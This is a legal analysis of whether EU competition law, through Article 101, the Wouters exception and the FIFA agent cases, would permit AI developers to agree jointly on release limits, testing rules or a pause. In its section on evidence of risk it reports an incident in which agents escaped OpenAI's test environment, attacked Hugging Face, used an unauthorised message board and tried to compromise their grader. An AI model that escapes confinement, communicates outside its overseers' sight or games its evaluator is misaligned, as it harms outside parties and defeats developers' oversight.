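The Court held that a competition authority must disapply, or disregard, a national law that requires companies to infringe Article 101. But the authority may not penalise the companies for having obeyed that law earlier, and the law also protects them from claims by other businesses over that conduct. This protection ends for future conduct once the authority's decision to disapply the law is final. If the law merely encouraged the infringement or made it easier, the authority may penalise past conduct too, but it must treat the law as a mitigating factor when setting the fine.

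The Court then explained why the defence might largely fail on a close reading of the law. The ministry fixed the price of matches, but manufacturers could still have competed in other ways. The law required production quotas without saying how to calculate them, and the manufacturers exchanged and transferred quotas among themselves. The CIF had also agreed to buy matches from Swedish Match, one of Europe's main producers, which agreed in return not to enter the Italian market directly. The Commission thought the agreement showed how much freedom the CIF had. The Court left it to the Italian court to decide whether the law had ruled out competition.

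A law that ordered every developer to stop training for twelve months once a model broke into 60 networks would give developers strong protection, because they would have nothing to settle among themselves. A law that required developers to reduce their total training but let them divide up the reduction would protect them much less. Their division would resemble the match quotas, and an authority could penalise it even though the law required a reduction.

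A developer that relies on this defence should expect to have to prove it because, according to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), a company that invokes a defence must show that its conditions are satisfied. The developer would need to point to the provision that forced it to act, and a minister's letter or speech would not be enough.

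### Encouragement from Washington and Brussels

Government encouragement does not by itself take an agreement outside Article 101, as the French beef case shows. In 2001, consumers stopped buying beef because of mad cow disease, and prices collapsed. That October, six federations of French farmers and slaughterers agreed on minimum prices and a temporary halt to imports after the French agriculture minister pressed them to reach a deal. In 2003 the Commission fined all six, although it reduced the fines partly because of the minister's intervention. The General Court upheld the finding of infringement in 2006.

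The White House accord has no legal force, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) pointed out. It therefore could not protect a release limit from Article 101 if the signatories later agreed to one at a meeting.

The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants from Washington would not help in Europe either. American wood pulp exporters tried a similar argument in 1988, because US antitrust law exempted export cartels like theirs. The Court of Justice rejected it because the exemption allowed a cartel but did not require one, so the exporters could obey both legal systems. A US statute that ordered developers to pause would be a harder case, since obeying it might mean breaking EU law.

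US officials did not seem eager to grant a waiver in any case. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to an article on Mondaq. He feared they wanted to make it harder for new companies to compete. Perlman reported that a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

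Ursula von der Leyen went further than any of them in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. She mentioned recent incidents with rogue AI agents and said that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added, as quoted by Business Standard. She offered to invite the main laboratories for talks but did not say what form the EU's support would take.

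By early December 2026 the press had not reported any such meeting. EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in Dublin in November, where they heard from Mistral chief executive Arthur Mensch and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

The Commission's presence at the meeting would not necessarily make it safe under Article 101. A state official chaired the Italian committee that allocated match quotas, but the manufacturers' side had four of the five votes and could outvote him. Officials could stop a discussion of launch dates, but their presence would not turn an agreement between the companies into public policy.

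### The AI Act, the Code of Practice and standards

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Ekonomist, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that compliance was mandatory and that the Commission had sent its first requests for information.

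These duties fall on each developer separately. A developer that tests its own model and delays the launch because the results are bad is not coordinating with anyone, so it needs no defence under Article 101. The Act does not require developers to use the Intrusion Test, a threshold of 20 networks or a 30-day wait. If five developers agreed on these, an authority would treat the choices as the developers' own, much as the Court treated the match quotas.

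The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A company can hardly standardise a test alone, so the legislature must have expected developers to work together on methods. This is good evidence that a common test serves a legitimate purpose. But the Act does not compel developers to agree on a test, because they can also use one that scientists or a public body have standardised.

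The joint pause gets no help from the Act, which, as Huijts noted, generally leaves out models that stay inside a laboratory.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers may rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act until a harmonised standard is available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

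That chapter is the closest thing in EU law to the release limit. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and undertakes to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. OpenAI could therefore adopt the threshold of 20 networks on its own and cite the Code as the reason. The five developers could not say that the Code required them to adopt it together, because the Code leaves the criteria to each signatory. A claimant could also use the Code to argue that separate limits would have worked just as well.

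Attacking the Code itself as a cartel would be far-fetched, because independent experts drafted it and the Commission assessed it before recommending it to companies. Drafting by independent experts was one of the features the Osservatorio lacked. Agreements among the signatories about how strictly to apply the Code do not have the same protection.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers, but it may comply in another way. Companies send many of the experts who write these standards, so the process can favour the largest companies.

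A harmonised standard is not automatically outside Article 101. A Swedish company, EMC Development, complained that the European cement standard kept its cheaper cement off the market. The Commission examined the complaint under competition law, found the standard-setting procedure open and transparent and the standard not binding, and rejected the complaint. The General Court upheld the rejection in 2010. If the Intrusion Test became a harmonised standard through a similar procedure, the testing rule would have a strong case for falling outside Article 101. The developers would weaken that case if they promised one another to use no other test.

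| Instrument | Must developers follow it? | What remains exposed under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Yes | A common threshold, evaluator or waiting period that the developers choose together |
| Code of Practice | No, but it is an accepted way to show compliance | An agreement among signatories on which risks to accept |
| Harmonised standard | No, but it creates a presumption of compliance | A closed drafting process, or a promise to use nothing else |
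| Von der Leyen's invitation | No | Everything the companies agree as a result |

### Complying together

Under both the Code and the standards, rivals work out together how to obey the law, which worries some competition lawyers. A post on the European Law Blog calls this collective compliance and argues that the EU increasingly relies on it. Regulators know less than companies about a new technology, so they bring the companies together to learn from them. The companies do not each have to solve the same problem, but they may also find out what their rivals intend to do.

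The post's best examples are documents that sound purely technical. A risk assessment can reveal where a company feels vulnerable and where it plans to invest, a testing protocol can reveal how much it expects to spend on compliance, and an implementation plan can reveal when it will release its next model. If companies compete on safety, as the Commission has already accepted they do on privacy, a rival may learn as much from such details as it would from a price list in an older industry. The post suggests that exchanging them might in principle even be a restriction by object.

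The main precedent is *Banco BPN* (2024). For years, large Portuguese banks had told one another the interest margins they planned to charge on loans and how much they had lent. Consumer law required them to publish some of their terms. According to the European Law Blog, the Court held that an exchange required by law does not infringe Article 101 if it affects the market no more than compliance already does. The Portuguese competition court concluded that the banks had gone beyond what the law required and upheld the infringement finding, but an appeal court later held that the case was time-barred.

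This test is easy to apply to the 30-day notice in the testing rule. The AI Act does not require developers to announce a launch a month ahead, so any warning to rivals is an influence on the market that the developers have added themselves. The score is less of a problem because rivals can usually measure what a model can do soon after its release, and customers benefit from knowing.

The argument about collective compliance is stronger as a warning than as a prediction. The Portuguese banks exchanged future prices, and nobody has yet shown that AI developers learned anything comparable from drafting a safety code. Article 101 does not protect a company's interest in its rivals being less safe, and a laboratory that explains how it detects a dangerous capability helps its rivals become safer.

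The post also criticizes the EU for designing these schemes without addressing competition law, which leaves companies to deal with it on their own. REACH, an older EU regulation on chemicals, avoids this problem. It requires companies to share safety data so that they do not repeat animal tests, and forbids them to exchange information about production volumes and market shares when they do. The AI Act has no comparable clause for developers who work on codes. Developers could get much the same protection by sending sensitive results to the AI Office or an independent evaluator, who would give other developers only what they need to test their own models.

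### What the Commission can and cannot give

The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies had requested so many that more than 37,000 cases were pending by 1967. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2003)467* (2003) describes the reform as a move from authorisation to a "legal exception system", in which companies need no approval. Constantin noted in September that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance to coordinate on AI safety, and that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

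Companies can still ask for informal guidance under a notice that the Commission revised in 2022. They must describe an agreement they have made or genuinely plan to make, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. The Commission may decline to answer, and any answer it publishes must be useful beyond the companies' own case. It published its first letters under the notice in 2025, including one on sustainability.

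The Commission can act quickly. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to the generic medicines industry, whose members wanted to coordinate production to prevent hospital shortages of essential drugs. The letter is a helpful precedent for AI developers because that request also came from rivals with an urgent safety reason. But the medicine makers wanted to increase output, whereas the joint pause would reduce it.

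The testing rule and the release limit would suit a guidance letter better. The developers could submit the threshold, the evaluator's criteria and the appeal procedure, and adjust them if the Commission objected. The Commission would be unlikely to fine a company that followed the letter in good faith, but a customer or rival could still sue the company in a national court and win.

A decision under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 would give more security. The Commission can find that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because it falls outside Article 101(1) or because it meets the conditions of Article 101(3). The first ground seems wide enough to include the Wouters exception. National courts and authorities may not contradict such a decision. According to the regulation's preamble, the power is meant for exceptional cases, particularly new types of agreement that the case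 law has not settled. An AI release limit fits that description well.

The Commission had still not used the power when it published its evaluation of the regulation in 2024, and no decision of this kind on AI is known. Companies cannot apply for one. The Commission would first have to publish a summary of its plans and give outsiders at least a month to comment, so Mistral and others could object before the decision and challenge it in the General Court afterwards. National authorities cannot make such a decision instead, because the Court held in *Tele2 Polska* (2011) that they may close a case but may not declare that there was no infringement.

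An Article 10 decision states what the law already is, so the Commission could not use one to approve a joint pause merely because its president wanted it. If the Commission regarded the pause as a restriction by object, it would have to find that the pause met all four conditions of Article 101(3). Teresa Ribera's department, which has shown little enthusiasm for reducing competition in AI, would prepare the decision. Von der Leyen's support for pacing would therefore be most useful if it led to legislation that bound every developer.

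## Is AI safety a legitimate objective that companies may pursue together?

An agreement qualifies for the Wouters exception only if it pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest. The Court of Justice has never ruled on AI safety, but public safety can probably be such an objective, since the Court has accepted athletes' health and road safety. The phrase "AI safety" is more of a problem because it covers several aims, one of which is a complaint about competition. Opponents would also cite two judgments in which EU courts told companies to leave action against dangerous or illegal businesses to the authorities.

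### Objectives the Court has accepted

The Court has never published a list of legitimate objectives, but one can be put together from its judgments.

| Objective | Judgment | Rule in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' independence and secrecy, to protect clients and the administration of justice | *Wouters* (2002) | Ban on partnerships with accountants |
| Athletes' health and fair sport | *Meca-Medina* (2006) | Doping limit and suspensions |
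| Quality of accountants' work | *OTOC* (2013) | Compulsory training |
| Road safety | *API* (2014) | Minimum haulage costs |
| Regular competitions and stable squads | *Tondela* (2026) | Agreement not to hire rivals' players |
| Integrity of competitions | *ROGON* (2026) | German rules on players' agents |
| Ethical standards for agents, and protection of their clients and of inexperienced players | *RRC Sports* (2026) | FIFA's rules on agents |

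A legitimate objective is not enough to justify a rule. The Court upheld only the first two rules in the table. It rejected the training rules and the haulage costs, although it did not object to their aims.

The list of legitimate objectives is longer if it includes free-movement law, where the Court applies almost the same test. In *Royal Antwerp*, one of the December 2023 judgments, the Court recognised the training of young players as one (Villanueva, 2024). In *RRC Sports*, it also accepted the aims of avoiding conflicts of interest and placing agents under one set of rules with a single supervisor (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23*, 2026).

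Most of these objectives protect people who depend on someone else's conduct and cannot easily check it. A client cannot see whether a lawyer's partner passes on secrets, and other drivers cannot inspect a lorry's brakes. A seventeen-year-old footballer may not know that his agent also works for the club that wants to buy him. A patient whose hospital is vulnerable to automated cyberattacks is in a similar position.

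The objectives also concern the activity that the rule-maker regulates. Advocate General Emiliou wanted to make this a condition, so that FIFA could protect young athletes but perhaps not the environment. Giorgio Monti, writing for Wolters Kluwer, sees no reason for the limit and thinks the skating union could forbid events in Qatar because cooling a rink in the desert does so much environmental damage. This disagreement does not affect AI safety rules, because the danger of a model is as close to developers' business as doping is to sport. It would matter if developers agreed on a rule about job losses.

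As in *ROGON*, the lack of a public mandate did not matter in *RRC Sports*. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* explains that the Court allowed FIFA to pursue the objectives in the table.

### Aims that do not count

In *ROGON and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union requires objectives that "are not, in themselves, anticompetitive". The Court has not defined this phrase, but a change to the facts of *Wouters* shows what it must mean. Suppose the Dutch Bar had banned partnerships with accountants to stop the big accounting firms from taking its members' clients. Its aim would then have been to reduce the number of competitors, and evidence that the ban worked could not have justified it. The Bar's real aim, protecting lawyers' independence, can be described without mentioning competitors.

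Purely economic aims do not count either. The FIFA rules in *RRC Sports* required agents to hold a licence and pass probity checks, capped their pay and banned fees for future transfers, according to Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance of Ancillary Services* (2026). White & Case reports that the Court held it a purely economic aim to correct information asymmetries, where one side of a deal knows more than the other, or to make agents' pay more transparent.

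The limit fits an exception that the Court probably borrowed from free movement law, where it has long refused to let states justify barriers on purely economic grounds. It also makes sense within competition law, because if repairing a market counted as a public-interest aim, every trade association could decide how much competition its own market needed. Companies that think less competition would make a market work better can still argue this under Article 101(3).

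This affects how the developers should defend the testing rule. At the object stage, they can usefully argue that published scores let hospitals compare models. Under the exception, that argument sounds like a case for correcting an information asymmetry, so they would do better to argue that publication lets outside researchers spot a dangerous model before criminals use it.

The word "purely" leaves room for partly economic aims. In *CONI*, decided on the same day as *RRC Sports*, two former directors of Juventus challenged their two-year bans for approving false accounts. The Court accepted, under free-movement law, that accurate accounts can serve the proper conduct of competitions, because a club that inflates its profits can afford better players. A developer may therefore admit that it also has a commercial interest in preventing a disaster.

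A national court must also check that a rule genuinely pursues its objective and not merely economic interests, according to Withers' *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice*. FIFA had barred agents from approaching players who had an exclusive contract with another agent until the contract's last two months, saying this would give players a clear period in which to choose. But the player's existing agent could renegotiate at any time, so the Court held that this rule did not pursue that aim consistently. The release limit would have the same flaw if the five developers exempted models already on sale that break into more than 20 networks.

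Courts have reason to look closely at a claimed public purpose, because companies can easily invent one afterwards. Emiliou warned that a justification "may be knocked together ex post". One American antitrust expert surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the same argument could then be made for other social and economic goals.

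### Public safety in the Treaties and the AI Act

Emiliou also wrote that an objective must be "worthy of protection under EU Law". Monti asks how anyone could recognise such an objective if it cannot be traced to the Treaties. Public safety can be traced to them. Article 168 TFEU requires a high level of human health protection in all EU policies, and Articles 36 and 52 name public security and health among the grounds on which states may restrict trade and services.

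Health has a firmer basis in the Treaty than sport. Villanueva explains that in *Superleague* the Court refused to treat Article 165, on sport, as a provision of general application, partly because of its position in the Treaty. Article 9, which requires the EU to take account of human health in everything it does, is in the part headed "provisions having general application". The Court has accepted the regularity of football matches as a legitimate objective without a binding Treaty provision behind it, so it could hardly reject the safety of hospitals.

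In *Bosman*, the 1995 case about footballers' transfers, the Court held that private parties as well as states may rely on public policy, public security and public health, and that these grounds mean the same whoever invokes them. This answers the possible objection that public security is a matter for states.

*API* is the closest precedent on whether AI safety can be a legitimate objective. The Osservatorio, an association of undertakings, set Italy's haulage costs. The Court said that road safety could be a legitimate objective but rejected the costs as a way of achieving it. Road safety rules protect third parties from a product that customers are happy to buy, as the release limit would.

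The AI Act gives the developers further support because the legislature has described the danger in it, so a court would not have to take the developers' word that such risks concern the public. The Act defines systemic risk to include actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must be specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and capable of spreading at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and users that depend on the model. The preamble mentions help with making weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

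The definition fits some dangers better than others. A criminal who misuses a model on sale causes harm through the value chain. But an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory has no customers, so the developers would have to rely on the Treaties and *API* instead.

### Four aims under one name

A court would not accept "AI safety" as a single objective if the developers used it to cover different things.

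Preventing misuse is the easiest aim to defend, and it closely resembles road safety. The release limit would keep criminals from using a model to break into real networks. The victims of such break-ins would mostly be people who never bought the model.

**Preventing loss of control** means keeping AI systems from acting against their developers' instructions in ways that the developers cannot stop. This is a public-interest aim if outsiders could be hurt. A developer that only wants to keep an agent from deleting the company's files has an ordinary business problem, which it can solve without its rivals. Developers that work together would therefore have to concentrate on harm outside the laboratory.

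**Giving research time to catch up** is harder to classify. According to Holland & Knight's summary, Amodei argues that developers are using AI to build better AI, so each generation of models follows the last more quickly, while safety research, testing and governance fall behind. Time has no public value of its own. If the developers say that their aim is slower progress, they have only described the restriction, as the Dutch Bar would have done if it had said that its aim was fewer partnerships with accountants. They need to say what the time is for, such as finding a reliable way to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers. The objective is then to prevent loss of control, and the court can ask whether twelve months would help.

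The governance argument is weaker. A pause might give legislators time to write better laws, but they can impose one themselves if they want it. Companies that slow down on their behalf are guessing what legislators would choose.

**Easing competitive pressure** is the aim most likely to fail. Many advocates of a pause say that developers neglect safety because they fear falling behind. This may be true, but an agreement to relieve that pressure is an agreement to compete less. Under the case law, its aim is either anticompetitive in itself or, as an attempt to correct a market failure, purely economic.

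Italy argued in *API* that hauliers who compete too hard on price might cut corners on safety. The Court treated road safety as the objective, rather than the protection of hauliers from competition, and examined the claim about price pressure when it asked whether minimum costs would achieve that objective. AI developers should likewise name the prevention of break-ins or loss of control as their objective, and mention the race between them only to explain why none of them can achieve it alone.

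According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also wants to pace development in a way that preserves America's competitive lead over China. That goal would be awkward in a European court. The EU has no obvious public interest in which foreign country's companies lead the market, and an opponent would quote this part of his proposal to argue that safety was not the only aim. The developers should keep this goal out of any agreement that applies in Europe.

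### May companies police safety themselves?

The strongest objection is that AI safety is in the public interest, but protecting it is the authorities' job. It comes mainly from *Hilti*, a 1991 judgment of what is now the General Court.

Hilti made nail guns for the construction industry, as well as the cartridge strips that power them and the nails they fire. Two other companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made cheaper nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti, which had between 70 and 80 per cent of the market for such nails, tied the sale of its cartridge strips to the purchase of its own nails. The Commission fined it 6 million ecus (the euro's forerunner) for abusing a dominant position. Hilti argued that its rivals' nails were substandard and could be dangerous, and that it had a duty of care to the people who used its guns.

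The court rejected this defence. British law already penalised the sale of dangerous products and misleading claims about them, and British authorities could enforce it. It was therefore not a dominant company's role to remove from the market products that it regarded, rightly or wrongly, as dangerous. Hilti had also weakened its case by never asking those authorities to act. The Commission added that Hilti had told its sales staff not to criticise the rival nails in writing.

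*Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013) extended the point to agreements between companies. Three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that needed bank accounts to operate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-68/12* (2013) records the Slovak competition authority's view that the banks were unhappy about profits they had lost to Akcenta. The authority fined each bank between about 3.2 and 3.8 million euros. One bank argued that Akcenta was operating illegally because it had no licence. The Court held that this was irrelevant because the agreement had the object of restricting competition, and that enforcing the law is a task for public authorities, not private companies.

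None of the banks had challenged Akcenta's legality before the investigation began. The law firm Kinstellar says this leaves open whether companies that complain to the authorities first might have more leeway, but it thinks this unlikely given the Court's reasoning.

For AI, the objection is that five companies deciding together which models are too dangerous to sell would be doing the Commission's work without its accountability. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and fine a developer that refuses.

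The best reply is that Hilti and the Slovak banks acted against other companies' businesses without changing their own products or practices, whereas under the release limit each developer holds back its own model. This reply fails if the developers apply the rule to outsiders. If they persuaded cloud companies to refuse a rival's untested model, they would be in much the same position as the Slovak banks. They should report the untested model to the Commission instead.

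*Meca-Medina* also shows that *Hilti* did not ban private safety rules in general. States regulate medicines and some punish doping, yet the Court accepted that the International Olympic Committee could protect athletes' health with its own rules. The cases seem to differ because athletes compete under the Committee's rules, whereas Eurofix and Bauco had never agreed to let Hilti judge the safety of their nails.

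The developers could also reply that the law has gaps. The reasoning in *Hilti* depended on British laws and authorities that could deal with the nails. The AI Act generally does not cover models that are still inside a laboratory, and Huijts finds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not help much when a model is not part of a regulated service. There may therefore be no authority to which a developer could report a rival's dangerous training run.

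An opponent could answer that the legislature left this gap on purpose. The AI Act's preamble says that the law should not undermine research and development, so companies that stop one another's research would be overriding that choice. But the legislature only exempted research from legal duties, and did not forbid developers to be careful. The objection is stronger against the joint pause, under which a developer gives up research it might have wanted to do, than against an agreed standard for keeping models confined during tests.

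The objection is therefore strongest for models already on sale and weakest where no authority has power to act. Because the release limit covers models that are about to go on sale, the developers should tell the Commission about a dangerous result before they rely on their own rule. Hilti did not report its safety concerns to the authorities, which suggested that it was protecting its sales.

### Evidence of risk

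The developers would have to support their objective with convincing evidence. Their most vivid example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. According to Holland & Knight, the agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The firm considers this the first verified case of a big AI company losing control of its own model in such a test.

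This is good evidence that loss of control can hurt outsiders, but it does not support all three rules equally. About 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal research model, which a limit on releases would not have covered. The testing rule might even increase the danger, because the Intrusion Test also involves models trying to break into computers, so the rule would need to require that the models be kept confined. To justify the release limit, the developers would need evidence that criminals had used models already available, or test results that predict such use.

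AI developers should commission independent studies before they sign a safety agreement, particularly as they would be testifying about their own products. In *Meca-Medina* the Court judged the nandrolone limit by the science available at the time. Hilti gave the court several technical reports on its rivals' nails, but none showed that independent experts had found the nails dangerous when Hilti was acting against them.

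The companies would also face experts who disagree with them. EU courts have dealt with such disagreement in health cases by applying the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. The Court of Justice relied on this reasoning in 1998, when it upheld the Commission's ban on British beef exports during the mad cow crisis.

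*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) sets out the limits of the precautionary principle. The Council of the EU had banned an antibiotic used in animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although scientific advisers had not found an immediate risk. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof and may depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture.

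A court applying this standard to AI would not have to decide which experts were right. Automated break-ins would meet it fairly easily, because researchers can measure them and at least one company has suffered them. Claims that a future model could escape all human control are harder to support, because they depend on forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. A court might accept them as a reason for further testing but hesitate to treat them as the main reason for a joint pause.

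It is uncertain whether companies can rely on the precautionary principle. In *Pfizer*, the court stressed that deciding how much risk society should accept is a political responsibility, and that scientific expertise alone does not entitle anyone to exercise it. AI developers have the expertise but not the political responsibility. They would also gain from some of the restrictions they called precautionary, whereas the Council had no commercial interest in the antibiotic it banned.

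The developers could reasonably rely on the same standard of evidence as the authorities without claiming the same discretion. The Court also lets member states rely on precaution when they restrict trade in food, and the Wouters exception follows free-movement law in most other respects. It would be odd to require conclusive proof from a private body that restricts only its own members when a state can ban a product for everyone on weaker evidence. A court would probably still give the developers less benefit of the doubt than it gives a government.

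An emergency would not remove the need for evidence. In *Case C-133/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not accept even the pandemic in itself as an excuse for the Portuguese clubs. Precautionary measures are also meant to be provisional, so that authorities can revise them when they learn more. Developers who relied on the precautionary principle should set a date for reviewing the threshold of 20 networks and give independent researchers enough access to test whether it is wrong.

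## What must be shown about necessity and proportionality?

Besides a legitimate objective, developers who rely on the Wouters exception must show that their rule works, that nothing milder would work as well, and that its harm to competition is not out of proportion to its aim. The Court of Justice accepted that Italy's minimum haulage costs could aim at road safety, but still rejected them. In *RRC Sports*, decided on 16 July 2026, the Court examined FIFA's rules on football agents one by one with these requirements in mind.

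### The three questions

Paragraph 38 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) orders these requirements as suitability, necessity, and then the balance between the rule's aim and its harm to competition.

Suppose the taxi firms in a town agree that no driver will work more than ten hours a day, because tired drivers cause accidents. The agreement is suitable if drivers become more dangerous after ten hours and the firms apply the limit consistently. If they exempt owners who also drive, a court will doubt that safety is the aim.

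The restriction is necessary if no less restrictive measure would prevent as many accidents. Compulsory rest breaks might prevent as many and leave more taxis on the road.

Even a necessary limit can be disproportionate. If the town has so few drivers that nobody can get a taxi after midnight, the harm may outweigh the gain. How much harm is acceptable depends on the aim, so preventing attacks on hospitals can justify more harm than making football matches attractive to watch.

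A milder measure counts against a rule only if it is equally effective. For example, Scotland had to defend a minimum price for alcohol under free-movement law. In 2015 the Court of Justice suggested that higher taxes might restrict trade less. Two years later the UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price because it targeted the cheap, strong drinks that heavy drinkers buy, which a general tax rise would not do.

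### Who has to prove it, and how well

Since *Royal Antwerp*, the association that made the rule must support both the rule and its aims with convincing arguments and evidence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), FIFA had to prove that its public-interest objectives existed, and the national court had to verify them.

This test is much stricter than the one in *Wouters*, where it was enough that the Dutch Bar could reasonably have considered its ban necessary. An association should now lose if the evidence is evenly balanced, although such evidence would have been enough for the Bar.

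The burden probably has a limit, though. In the Scottish case the Court held that a state need not prove that no other conceivable measure could achieve its aim. The Court has not decided whether the same applies to private associations. If it does, the Developers' Association would have to address the obvious alternatives and those its opponent proposes, but not every conceivable one.

The Court also held in that case that national judges must consider the evidence available when they rule, not only what the state knew when it acted. The swimmers in *Meca-Medina* could not rely on later science because they were challenging a Commission decision, which EU judges assess as of its date. Developers sued in 2029 over a threshold they set in 2027 might therefore have to defend it on the evidence available in 2029.

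To justify the release limit, the developers would first have to show that models which break into many simulated networks in the Intrusion Test also help criminals break into real ones. If a model that scored 30 had caused no more trouble after release than one that scored 10, the threshold of 20 would have no basis. The developers would also need a record of the thresholds they rejected and why. A claimant would search the same files for messages about how badly the limit would hurt a rival.

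The developers would also need an estimate of how much danger the rule removes, because without one a court cannot tell whether a milder measure would remove as much.

### FIFA's rules on agents

FIFA adopted its Football Agent Regulations in December 2022. A German agent and his company asked a court in Mainz to stop FIFA from applying several of the rules, and that court referred questions to the Court of Justice. Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026) explains that the Court identified two of these rules as restrictions by object. The Mainz court must fully analyse the effects of the others before it considers the exception.

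| FIFA's rule | Restriction by object? | Can the exception justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents need a licence | No | Left to the Mainz court |
| Cap on agents' fees | No | Suitable; the Mainz court must look for milder means |
| Agents lose unpaid fees when a player moves again | Yes, on most readings | No, if it is a restriction by object |
| Limits on acting for several sides of a transfer | No | Suitable; the Mainz court must look for milder means |
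| Agents report their deals to FIFA | No | In principle, yes |
| FIFA discloses the details of every deal | No | No, because anonymised data would be enough |
| Agents may not approach a rival's exclusive client until the last two months | Yes | No, and it also fails Article 101(3) |

An applicant for a FIFA agent's licence must pass an exam, have no convictions for certain offences, and never have been banned for two years or more by a sports body or other regulator for misconduct. According to the Court's digest, the conditions about past offences and bans appear justified under free-movement law. Agents must also accept FIFA's rules, Swiss law by default and the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), explains that accepting FIFA's rules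 restricts the freedom to provide services only if the rules themselves would deter agents from working abroad.

The fee cap lets an agent who acts only for the player take up to 5 per cent of the first $200,000 of the player's annual pay and 3 per cent of the rest. For a player on $1 million a year, the maximum is $34,000 a year. White & Case reports that the Court found the cap was not a rigid price ceiling and did not prevent agents from competing on price or quality. Chaparro Yedro, a Spanish lawyer, links the cap to FIFA's aim in *El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol*. A limited fee gives an agent less reason to act against the client's interest, for example by steering a teenager to whichever club pays the agent most.

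He also writes that the Court validated the cap. That goes too far, because the Mainz court can still find that a milder rule would protect players just as well. Courts had disagreed about the cap for years. Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026) lists an English tribunal that found it restricted competition by object and by effect, and German and Spanish courts that issued interim orders against FIFA's rules. The Court of Arbitration for Sport had found that the cap restricted competition only by effect and that the exception justified it.

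An agent who represents both the selling club and the player has a reason to favour whichever pays better. FIFA therefore forbids most combinations of clients, but lets an agent act for both the player and the buying club if they agree. The Court found these limits suitable and not obviously disproportionate. The claimants' best remaining argument may be that FIFA's exception also allows a conflict of interest, because a player and a buying club have opposing interests over wages. If consent is enough protection there, FIFA must explain why it would not be enough for other combinations.

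FIFA may make agents upload information about their deals so it can check whether they obey the rules. But it also planned to show clubs, players and other agents the details of every transaction, including each agent's pay. The Court thought this went further than necessary. FIFA therefore cannot use the exception for this rule, but the rule infringes Article 101(1) only if the Mainz court finds that it restricts competition.

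Suppose an agent places a striker with a club on a four-year contract and collects his fee in instalments. After a year, the striker moves to another club with a new agent. Under FIFA's rule, the old agent could lose the remaining instalments for work he had already done. The Court considered this arbitrary, but commentators disagree on how far the ruling goes. Macfarlanes says the rule is one of two that the Court found directly incompatible with Article 101. Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, in *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations' Governance*, write more cautiously that it "could amount to" a restriction by object, and Latham & Watkins thinks the Court left the final decision to the court in Mainz.

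The disagreement may come from FIFA's drafting. Chaparro Yedro says the forfeiture can be derived from the article, so the Mainz court may still have to decide whether the article has this effect. If it does, the rule is a restriction by object and the exception is unavailable.

**Approaches to clients.** The ruling is clearer on approaches, and the press release singles out this rule as apparently incompatible with the ban on cartels "in any event". The rule made an agent's rivals wait before approaching the client but let the agent renegotiate at any time. This unequal treatment made the rule inconsistent with FIFA's stated aim, made it a restriction by object, and ruled out any efficiency gain under Article 101(3).

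FIFA might have saved the rule by applying it to everyone. After the judgment, FIFA announced that it would invite agents' representatives to a meeting to seek an agreed solution before its new transfer system started on 1 January 2027.

The Court added a similar comparison under Article 102. FIFA may abuse its dominant position by exploiting agents if a reasonably efficient federation would have chosen rules that served the same aims and harmed agents much less. A dominant Developers' Association would still have to look for less harmful rules even if Article 101 did not apply.

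### The geologists' fees

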